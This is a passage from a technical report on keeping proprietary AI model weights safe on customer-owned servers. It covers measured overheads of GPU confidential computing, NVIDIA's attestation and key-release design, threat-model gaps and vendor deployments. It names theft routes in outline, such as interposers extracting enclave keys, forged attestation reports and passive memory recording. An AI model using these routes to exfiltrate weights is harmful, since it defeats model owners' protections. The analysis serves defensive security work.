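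For a fully private model on an ordinary GPU, TransLinkGuard and MirageNet only make theft harder, and the attack on TransLinkGuard's fast version takes just a few hours of computing. According to *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), schemes with security guarantees are generally slow because the GPU has to exchange data with the enclave so often, while the efficient schemes are insecure. *Amulet* (2025) claims to avoid this trade-off, with provable security for the whole model and only two exchanges with the enclave per inference. A model owner should wait for other researchers to examine the proof and try to break the scheme before relying on it.

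Even a correct security proof for scrambling would assume a secure enclave, but a customer with an interposer can extract an enclave's keys. Scrambling therefore leaves the model owner exposed to the CPU's weaknesses, as GPU confidential computing does.

The price of protected GPUs is also a weaker reason to scramble a model on a server than on a workstation. At $30,000 each, eight H100s cost $240,000, about a quarter of the million-dollar annual licence that Zhu and colleagues give as an example. A customer who pays that much for a model is unlikely to accept a 13-fold slowdown to save on hardware. Scrambling makes more sense for a small model in a car or on a workstation, where a protected GPU might cost more than the model is worth.

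## Measurements of what link encryption costs

GPU confidential computing slows a server. The most detailed figures for current hardware come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai. They found that on Blackwell GPUs, protected mode lowers inference throughput (the number of tokens a server generates per second) by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 30 to 40% with poorly configured software. Training takes 10 to 13% longer.

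### A paired test on eight B200 GPUs

Asad and Grunseid ran every workload twice on one server with the same GPUs and disks, changing only whether the GPUs' protected mode and Intel TDX were both on or both off. The results therefore include the overhead of encrypting the CPU's memory as well as the links. They leave out the overhead of virtualisation, because both runs used a virtual machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* puts that overhead at 1.8 to 5.4% for models running on a CPU, and a customer who would otherwise do without a virtual machine incurs it too.

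| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | 1 | Median 1.2% of throughput, at worst 6.5%, over ten combinations of prompt and answer length |
| Nemotron, 120 billion weights | 1 | 1.7 to 2.8% of throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 4 | 1.5% of throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 2.8 to 3.6% of throughput |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 1 | 34 to 39% of throughput |
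| Training with 16-bit numbers, two models | 8 | 11 and 13% more time |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time |

The 24% is missing from the headline range for training, which covers only 16-bit numbers.

The MiniMax figures in the table are the most reliable, because Asad and Grunseid repeated each run five times. Most of their other results come from single runs, which they say vary by about two percentage points. Two runs with identical settings on eight GPUs gave losses of 1.1% and 4.8%.

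### The cost of each command

A program in the confidential VM sends its commands to the GPU over an encrypted channel. To measure how much time this adds, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that contains no AI software. Each command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 microseconds with it. Waiting for the GPU to finish took almost the same time in both modes.

A language model needs many commands for every token. The test program imitated a model with 36 layers, which takes about 181 commands per step:

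| How the program sends its commands | Unprotected step | Protected step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 3.71 ms |
| Recorded once and replayed as a whole | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 0.09 ms |

Such a recording is known as a CUDA graph. It removes almost the entire cost, because the program sends one command instead of 181.

The added time per command does not fully account for the first row. At 12.25 microseconds each, 181 commands add 2.2 ms, but the measured difference is 3.7 ms, or about 20 microseconds per command. Asad and Grunseid do not explain the gap. They do say that 12 microseconds is a minimum, since a command took about 31 microseconds in a protected group of eight GPUs, but this test used one GPU. The advice to use CUDA graphs holds whatever the cause of the gap.

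They also tested a real model with 9 billion weights in vLLM, which records each step in pieces. With eight requests at a time, throughput fell by one third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step took 2.3 ms longer, which Asad and Grunseid attribute to about 185 commands at 12 microseconds each. They do not say how they counted the commands, so the close match with the measured delay is weaker evidence for their explanation than it appears. They expect the added time to shrink to about 15% of a step on a busy server, where each step does more work for the same number of commands.

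### Software that waits for the GPU

The losses of 34 to 39% come instead from the way the serving program copies new tokens from the GPU to the CPU after each step. On an ordinary server, the program prepares the next step during the copy, but in protected mode the copy has to pass through the staging buffer, and the program stops until it is complete. With 64 requests at a time, Qwen3-8B fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, and the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%.

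The remedy is to have a separate thread do the waiting. Asad and Grunseid report that this cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, the same as without protection. The low figures for Qwen2.5-72B come from software with this change, but they are not directly comparable with those for Qwen3-8B. A model nine times as large takes longer over each step, so fixed delays matter less. As of June 2026, serving programs did not include the change as standard.

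In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) of Phala Network found the same problem in vLLM on a B300. With default settings, protection reduced throughput by 21%, from 4,522 to 3,550 tokens per second. When they stopped vLLM from preparing the next step early, the protected server reached 4,104 tokens per second.

Yin and Wang put the remaining loss from protection at about 1%, compared with the 4,153 tokens that an unprotected server reached with the same setting. But nobody would choose that setting on an unprotected server. Compared with the 4,522 tokens the customer could otherwise have had, the loss is 9%.

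They also tried moving the waiting to a separate thread, which closed about half the gap with 512 requests at a time. Throughput was 5,026 tokens per second before the change, 5,518 after it and 6,020 without protection. They write that the change closes up to 92% of the gap, but their table does not support this. The 92% is the server's throughput after the change as a share of its unprotected throughput.

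### The cost of encrypting NVLink

A model that runs on several GPUs has a further cost, because Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink. Asad and Grunseid measured it on four B200s. The losses below follow from their bandwidths:

| Operation | Unprotected | Protected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading through the copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12% |
| Reading by GPU programs | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | 18% |
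| Summing results across all GPUs (all-reduce) | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% |
| Sending different data to every GPU (all-to-all) | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% |
| Small write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The read speeds are presumably totals across all 12 sender-receiver pairs, since they far exceed what a single GPU's links can carry.

The paper reports a 10% loss for all-reduce and all-to-all, but its bandwidth figures give losses of 15.7% and 12.8%, respectively. Asad and Grunseid argue that these operations hide part of the slowdown from encryption by overlapping their transfers. That argument depends on the 10% figure, and if the bandwidths are right, the two operations lose about as much as plain copying.

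The respondent in the forum discussion *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* had predicted no loss of performance, because the hardware encrypts at close to the link's full speed. The measured losses are 10 to 18%, which is small for encryption at this speed.

How much throughput a customer loses depends on the workload. When GPUs split each layer of a model between them, they have to combine their results after every layer, so they exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt and little for each token of the answer. With 1,024-token prompts, MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs lost 14% of its throughput when generating 256-token answers and about 3% when generating 2,048-token answers. A customer who submits long documents and wants short answers will therefore see losses well above the headline figure.

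Using fewer GPUs reduces the traffic. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight and lost half as much to encryption. Another option is to give each GPU whole parts of the model instead of a share of every layer. In one such arrangement, the loss fell from 11% to 2% as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, whereas it rose from 9% to 14.5% when GPUs shared layers. Asad and Grunseid used different models and different numbers of GPUs in the two tests, so the arrangement may not explain the whole difference.

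Encryption slows training more because the GPUs constantly exchange data. The slowdown was far larger before Blackwell introduced NVLink encryption. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that training on four protected GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average as training without protection, and three times as long after tuning.

### How long it takes to load 140 GB of weights

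The bandwidth of the PCIe link matters mainly when the server loads the model, because the weights stay in the GPU's memory afterwards. A model with 70 billion weights (140 GB) fits on one B200. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for large transfers in protected mode, so loading this model takes at least 14 seconds. At PCIe 5.0's nominal 63 GB per second, it would take about 2.2 seconds.

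Elsewhere in the same paper, Asad and Grunseid report a protected speed of 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 unprotected. At the protected speed, transferring the same model would take 40 seconds. They do not reconcile their two figures for protected speed, but Yin and Wang's measurements on a B300, 11.3 GB per second protected and 55.5 unprotected, support the higher figure.

The bottleneck is the encryption on the CPU. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. Adding threads did not help, and with 16 threads the speed fell to 5.4 GB per second. They recommend spreading the load over several GPUs. Yin and Wang sped up transfers to a single GPU by opening several CUDA contexts (separate working sessions with the GPU). On the B300, they reached 34 GB per second, enough to transfer 140 GB in about four seconds.

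The loading software can affect loading time much more than encryption does. Yin and Wang loaded a 59 GiB model in protected mode, which took 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader and 8.4 seconds with their own under the best conditions. Transferring that much data over the link at 11.3 GB per second takes less than six seconds. They describe the difference between the loaders as a 34-fold slowdown and attribute it to the protected link, but protection was on in both cases and they give no loading time without it.

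The extra 12 seconds will hardly matter to most customers, because a model of this size takes roughly 160 seconds to start and a server that runs one model seldom restarts.

The delay does matter on a server that keeps switching between models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* tested this on an H100 with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, only one of which could be loaded at a time. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31 to 41%. With a limit of 40 seconds per request, the protected server met the deadline for about 50% of requests and the unprotected one for 70%. A model owner who licenses several models to one customer should therefore plan for enough GPU memory to hold them all.

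### NVIDIA's benchmark and the older Hopper results

NVIDIA published its own measurements for the B300, using a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights and a version of SGLang with the changes described above. Throughput fell by 2.0 to 7.5% with prompts of 1,024 tokens, and by 1.0 to 3.6% with prompts of 8,192. NVIDIA summarises this as up to 98% of unprotected performance, a figure from the favourable end of the range.

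NVIDIA lists time to first token among its measurements but omits it from the published table. Users notice this delay first, and it includes processing the prompt, when encrypted NVLink traffic adds the most overhead. The unprotected baseline ran without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs. If that option would have helped only the unprotected server, the true performance loss is larger than the table shows.

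Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* that Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.9% of its speed on an H100 and 8.8% on an H200. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports a loss of 4.4 to 7.5% for a similar model on an H100.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured almost no loss for Llama 3.1 70B on the H100 and conclude that the loss disappears as models grow. But their model, compressed to fit on one GPU, generated only 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 ms, so even several milliseconds of extra work per token would not have shown. A well-tuned 70B model is much faster and would probably lose a larger share of its speed.

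Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) later measured higher losses on an H100 in Google's cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* reports gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, as percentages of the protected throughput. As percentages of the unprotected throughput, which the other studies use, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The larger model probably lost more because it uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so its steps are short.

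They measured a 22% increase in the time to the first token for Mistral-7B, from 280 to 341 seconds. Waits of several minutes suggest that the server was overloaded. They sent 10 requests per second, while in their other test the unprotected server completed at most about 1.5 per second. The 22% therefore mostly reflects how much longer the queue became.

Together these results show that the performance loss from confidential computing varies too much to state as a single percentage. Yin and Wang measured losses from 1% to 28% on the same B300 server, depending on the model and the load. A model owner who promises a customer a certain speed should test the actual model with the customer's typical prompts.

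### Running the model on the CPU alone

A model that runs entirely inside a CPU's TEE avoids the GPU link and its overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* tested this with Llama 2 on Intel servers whose processors have built-in units for matrix arithmetic. Intel supplied the hardware and part of the funding.

On a single processor, an SGX enclave reduced throughput by 4.8 to 6.2% and a TDX virtual machine by 5.5 to 10.7%, compared with the same server without protection or virtualisation. These losses are close to those of a protected H100. The SGX and TDX losses come mostly from memory encryption and, with TDX, from virtualisation.

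When a model needed two processors, TDX's overhead rose to between 12 and 24%, partly because the processors encrypt the data they exchange and partly because the system software placed data in the wrong processor's memory. SGX's overhead rose to as much as 230%. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 was too big for one processor's memory, and when run on two it missed the study's target of 200 ms per token, which is roughly human reading speed.

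A GPU is still much faster than a CPU, but at the cloud rental prices in the study, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a protected CPU for short inputs and few simultaneous requests. The cost per token was about equal at 128 simultaneous requests, and longer inputs also favoured the GPU. On this evidence, a small model for one department could run economically on a CPU, while a large model for a whole company needs GPUs.

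*Confidential LLM Inference* also considers CPUs more secure than the H100 because they encrypt their main memory. But its test servers used fifth-generation Xeon processors, a generation that TEE.fail later attacked successfully.

### Benchmarks assume that the protection works

Like Asad and Grunseid, the other teams measured only how much the protection slows the server. Their benchmarks could not have revealed a theft, because a customer who forges an attestation report with an extracted key does not slow the server down.

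A faster result can reflect weaker protection, as in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, where NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption. Wang, Waqas and Smith ran their tests with secure boot off and say they make no claim about the security of their configuration. A model owner who is quoted a low overhead figure should therefore ask which protections were on during the test.

Yin and Wang describe the memory of Blackwell GPUs as unencrypted, as does Tinfoil (2026), a vendor that published its own benchmark. Neither source reports inspecting the memory's contents. In Yin and Wang's tests on a B300, pure calculation ran at full speed in protected mode, while a memory-access test ran 9% slower. They do not explain the difference.

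Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the confidential VM takes, both of which add to the loading time. NVIDIA notes that attestation normally happens once, at start-up, and does not slow individual requests.

The low figures also depend on software that the model owner has to approve, because a customer who installed a faster version without approval would fail attestation. If the model owner approves only an unmodified release, the customer may lose a third of the server's speed to a problem that a small patch would fix.

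## What deployments on customer hardware promise and exclude

NVIDIA's reference architecture describes how a model owner can install a proprietary model on a customer-owned server. It has two editions. One starts a confidential VM directly on the server. The other uses Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many machines, and runs each program in its own small confidential VM. The Kubernetes edition includes a page titled *Limitations and Open Questions*, dated 1 June 2026.

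### From encrypted delivery to inference

The procedure is almost the same in both editions. For a single server, NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives these steps:

1. The model owner builds and signs the image of the VM, encrypts the weights and writes a policy that sets the conditions for releasing the key.
2. The owner loads the key and the policy into a key management server on the customer's premises.
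3. The customer's operator configures the firmware, the host's system software and the GPU's protected mode, then starts the VM from the owner's image.
4. A verifier sends the VM a fresh random number. The VM collects evidence about the CPU, the GPU and its own software, and ties all of it to that number so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values.
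6. If everything matches, the key service sends the key to the VM over a secure channel.
7. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

The random number proves that the evidence is recent, but it does not tie the GPU's report to the CPU's, because a thief could forward the number to a GPU elsewhere.

The serving program runs inside the VM, and NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires the same of every component that can read the weights, prompts or intermediate results. NVIDIA's validated example disables remote login to the VM, so the customer's staff cannot log in, but they can start and stop the VM and receive figures on its health, speed and errors.

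### Who runs the key service

For a single server, NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses two products from the security company Fortanix, one to check the attestation evidence and one to store and release the keys. Fortanix can run both as an online service, which NVIDIA suggests for trials and managed services. For production systems that the customer manages, Fortanix and the customer's security team agree on a different arrangement. In either case, the model owner controls the policy for the model's key, while the customer controls the infrastructure.

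Jaiswal (2026), writing for Fortanix in *How Can Enterprises Deploy Proprietary AI Models On-Premises Without Exposing Enterprise Data*, says that the model owner keeps custody of the keys even when the key server is in the customer's building, and that the keys stay inside a boundary the customer's operator cannot access. Fortanix has had this boundary validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic devices. Devices at that level must resist physical tampering, and many erase their keys when someone opens the cover.

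However, each time the confidential VM starts, the key service sends it the key, and the VM runs on an ordinary server without such a housing. A customer who wants the key would therefore attack the server rather than the key service.

NVIDIA also says the architecture does not protect against a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service. The model owner should therefore make sure that no employee of the customer has an administrator account on either service, which is easiest if the owner runs them elsewhere.

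### Sites without a connection

A disconnected site needs its own key service and a stored copy of the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for its GPUs. NVIDIA allows sites to use a stored copy instead of fetching the values online.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires the system to withhold the key if the key service is down or the reference data is missing or out of date. A model that is already running has its key, so a short outage should not interrupt it, but the customer cannot restart the model until the fault is fixed.

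The model owner gives up more than the customer does at such a site. The owner cannot withdraw the key remotely or see who has requested it, and new certificate revocations take effect only when someone brings in the updated list. An expiry date on the reference data forces the customer to renew it periodically, but only if the customer cannot turn back the verifier's clock.

### Updates and revocation

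Almost any update changes a fingerprint that the verifier checks. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires that after a change to firmware, the host's kernel or a driver, someone confirm that the new combination is supported and register its reference values before the key service releases production keys again. A model owner who replaces the weights or their key registers the new version and retires the old key.

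The customer's operator can use an emergency procedure to restart or replace the VM, but NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* specifies that the procedure gives the operator no keys. If the repair changes a measured component, the model stays locked until the new measurement has been reviewed and approved.

A model owner can also disable a key, for example when a customer stops paying or comes under suspicion. In NVIDIA's test of this, decryption fails the next time the VM starts. The test doesn't cover a model that is already running, so a customer who never restarts the VM might keep using it. The owner could close this gap by having the serving program request permission regularly and stop if it gets no reply, though this would not suit a disconnected site.

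Disabling the key does nothing about weights that a thief has already copied.

### The promise and its exceptions

NVIDIA promises in its introduction that the model provider "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code" on the customer's premises. In the conclusion, NVIDIA states that "the model is secure" and protected from the infrastructure, the data owner and the operator.

The threat model is much narrower. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that people with privileged access should be unable to see the weights or keys "through normal platform control". It lists "side channels, or physical attack" among the things the architecture does not protect against.

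NVIDIA's reference architecture excludes physical attacks without defining them. Unlike Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, it makes no exception for basic ones, so it promises model owners no protection against any customer who opens the case.

The promise of "exclusive control" therefore holds against a customer who uses only software. But a customer who owns the server can also open it, and for that customer, the exclusion contradicts the promise.

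This matters in practice because TEE.fail covers both the Intel processors NVIDIA lists, which are fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, and the AMD processors in its validated example. That example is a Dell server with two Zen 5 EPYC 9555 processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, whose memory lies outside the GPU package.

Some of NVIDIA's publicity does not mention that physical attacks are excluded. NVIDIA's article on confidential AI factories lists only four things that its confidential containers do not cover: flaws in applications, attacks on availability, enclaves without hardware support, and network and storage security. A model owner should therefore ask for the threat model in writing and attach it to the contract.

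### Which developers ship their models this way

Google has the most developed offer. In April 2025, it announced that it would bring Gemini models to customers' premises on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, with confidential computing to protect both the customer's data and the model. Google Cloud named systems that customers can buy from Dell.

Google sells Gemini for on-premises use through Google Distributed Cloud, which comes in two versions. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) explains that the air-gapped version has no outside connection and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, and Google manages the software. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reports that Gemini became generally available in the air-gapped version first, and that early users included GovTech Singapore and the Japanese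 telecoms company KDDI.

Google and its partners also offer or plan arrangements in which someone other than the customer houses or runs the machines:

| Arrangement | Whose hardware | Who runs it | State of Gemini in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Distributed Cloud, connected | The customer's | The customer, with Google managing the software | Flash models in preview in April |
| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Supplied by Google | Varies; Airtel's staff run it on site for customers in India | Available; new search functions in October |
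| Cirrascale's data centres | In Cirrascale's buildings | Cirrascale, a cloud company | Available in April |
| Google Cloud Dedicated | In an isolated cloud for a region | Mainly a local partner | Planned, with no date as of November |

Only the connected version clearly matches the case of a customer who owns the server. NVIDIA reported in May 2026 that this version offered Gemini 3.0 in preview on Dell servers, secured by NVIDIA's confidential computing. Dell adds that the system uses a secure BIOS (the server's start-up firmware) and attestation. Google extended the offer to India in July. *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes Gemini running entirely within companies' own infrastructure.

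The latest additions went to the air-gapped version. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that defence and intelligence users can now search local text, audio and video with Gemini. TelecomTalk's *Airtel's Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity* describes the role of Airtel's staff in the Indian version. The terms for Cirrascale come from a press release in StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026).

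SpaceXAI is the other frontier developer with a clear commitment. At Dell's conference in May 2026, it announced it would bring its latest models to customers' Dell servers, with NVIDIA's confidential computing protecting the weights. DataCentreNews UK reports that Dell and SpaceXAI will offer Grok fully on the premises or partly in the cloud.

Mistral's position is less clear. Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era* describes Mistral's platform running on Dell racks with 72 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA's protected mode for Blackwell servers covers at most eight GPUs, so a model spread across such a rack would need some other protection.

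Reports conflict about OpenAI's plans. ServeTheHome counts OpenAI among the developers that will make frontier models available on customers' premises. NVIDIA, describing the same event, reports a more specific and more modest plan, in which OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, will connect to Dell's data platform, and OpenAI and Dell will explore connecting it to Dell's AI servers. Codex can connect to these systems while OpenAI keeps the weights in its own data centres. ServeTheHome also asked why Anthropic was missing from Dell's list of partners.

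Smaller developers may have more to gain, since a company without its own cloud finds it harder to reach regulated customers. Jaiswal writes that a leading voice AI company already installs its models at customers' sites with Fortanix's system, but he does not name the company.

Confidential cloud services are a different product from deployments on customer hardware, even when they use the same GPUs. Cohere, a developer of language models, aims to keep out privileged insiders at both the cloud provider and Cohere. Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk. That risk is smaller in a guarded cloud data centre than on a customer's premises.

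### What RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

The limits of these products were foreseeable from what researchers and developers had requested. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand state-sponsored groups and the most capable nations. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report sets three conditions for confidential computing at these levels: protection against physical attacks, a key that the TEE itself generates and stores, and code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed.

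In the same year, OpenAI called for trusted computing on accelerators, including GPUs that can prove their identity and weights that stay encrypted until they are loaded onto the GPU.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic followed in 2025 with a design study that lists deployment on customers' premises as one use. They describe two ways to deliver weights to an accelerator that has its own TEE. In the first, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. The CPU passes on data it cannot read, so the host needs no TEE. In the second, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator.

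NVIDIA's architecture decrypts the model file on the CPU, which leaves the weights exposed to attacks on the CPU's memory. If the accelerator decrypted the file instead, the model owner would have to trust its firmware to request the key and perform the decryption.

| Request | What NVIDIA's architecture provides in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPUs that prove their identity and state | Yes, since Hopper |
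| Weights encrypted until they reach the GPU | No. The confidential VM on the CPU decrypts them first |
| Protection against physical attacks | No. The threat model excludes them |
| A key that the TEE generates and stores | No. The model owner creates the key and sends it to the TEE |
| Specified and signed code | Yes |
| Audited code | Optional |

The missing items matter most for a model whose theft would be dangerous in itself. For such models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest going further by keeping the weights inside a protected area from the start of training, so that even their owner cannot read them directly. An owner who follows that advice would find it hard to justify sending the same weights to a building it does not control.

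### Contracts, housings and vendor staff

Where the hardware's protection stops, the model owner has to rely on other means, such as the licence. A licence can forbid the customer to open the server, require a record of every repair, give the owner a right to inspect, and set damages far above the licence fee. These terms should deter a company with assets and a reputation to lose. But an employee who plans to sell the weights has little to fear from the employer's contract, and the owner would still have to prove where a stolen copy came from.

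Cloud companies already make written promises about access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon's terms of service guarantee that its operators cannot access data on its Nitro servers. On a customer's premises, the customer would have to make that promise, and a third party would have to check it.

Seals on the case would help inspectors detect that someone had opened it, but they work only if the model owner's staff, or a company the owner trusts, does the repairs. Technicians need to replace failed disks and memory modules, and whoever replaces a memory module could insert an interposer at the same time. A housing that erases its secrets when opened, like those used in key servers, would give stronger protection, but it is harder to build around a large server that needs constant cooling and maintenance.

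A vendor can go further by supplying and running the whole rack. Google supplies the hardware for its air-gapped version, and Airtel's staff manage such systems on site. Vendor staff can control who opens a rack and notice unfamiliar equipment, but they can't watch the rack at all hours in someone else's building, and a government customer may not let them in.

Some buyers also want independence from the vendor, which conflicts with revocation. 葉 (2026) reports in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* that the partners who run Google Cloud Dedicated will be able to block updates and operate it for 12 months without any connection to Google. That protects the customer if a foreign government orders Google to cut off the service. If a site had the same freedom, a model owner would be unable to withdraw a key for a year.

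The surest safeguard is to keep the most valuable model off customer hardware. Google's April preview for customer-owned hardware covered its Flash models, the smaller and faster Gemini line. Google may have chosen them because they need fewer GPUs, and it has not given fear of theft as the reason. The choice still limits the damage, because a thief who breaks the protection gets a model that Google will soon replace. SpaceXAI has promised to deliver its latest models, which would put more at risk.

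### Audits and the record of thefts

NVIDIA leaves outside review to the parties. It suggests that high-security installations "may still call for source review, third-party audit", a list of software components, or proof that the source code produces the delivered program. None of the nine checks in its own acceptance tests involves opening the server. They test, for example, whether the system withholds the key from an altered VM or from a GPU outside protected mode.

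Outsiders have examined parts of the system and comparable ones. Fortanix's key store has FIPS validation, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a third party's review of the access limits on Amazon's Nitro servers. Neither covers whether a complete GPU server can withstand a customer who has it in the building for a year, which is what a model owner most needs to know. An auditor could test this by loading an openly published model onto a delivered server in place of the secret one, then trying to extract the weights with the equipment that Chuang and colleagues used.

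The absence of known thefts would be weak evidence that these installations are safe. Passive recording leaves no trace in the server's logs. If a thief obtains a key with a forged attestation report, the key service logs an ordinary successful release, and if the request comes during a normal restart, there is no extra entry for the owner to notice. The thief can then run the stolen copy on a private machine, where nobody outside the thief's organisation sees it.

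The installations are also new. In spring 2026, Google's version for customers' own servers was still in preview, and SpaceXAI had only announced its version. Thieves have had little time and few targets, and a model owner who discovered a theft might settle it privately with the customer.
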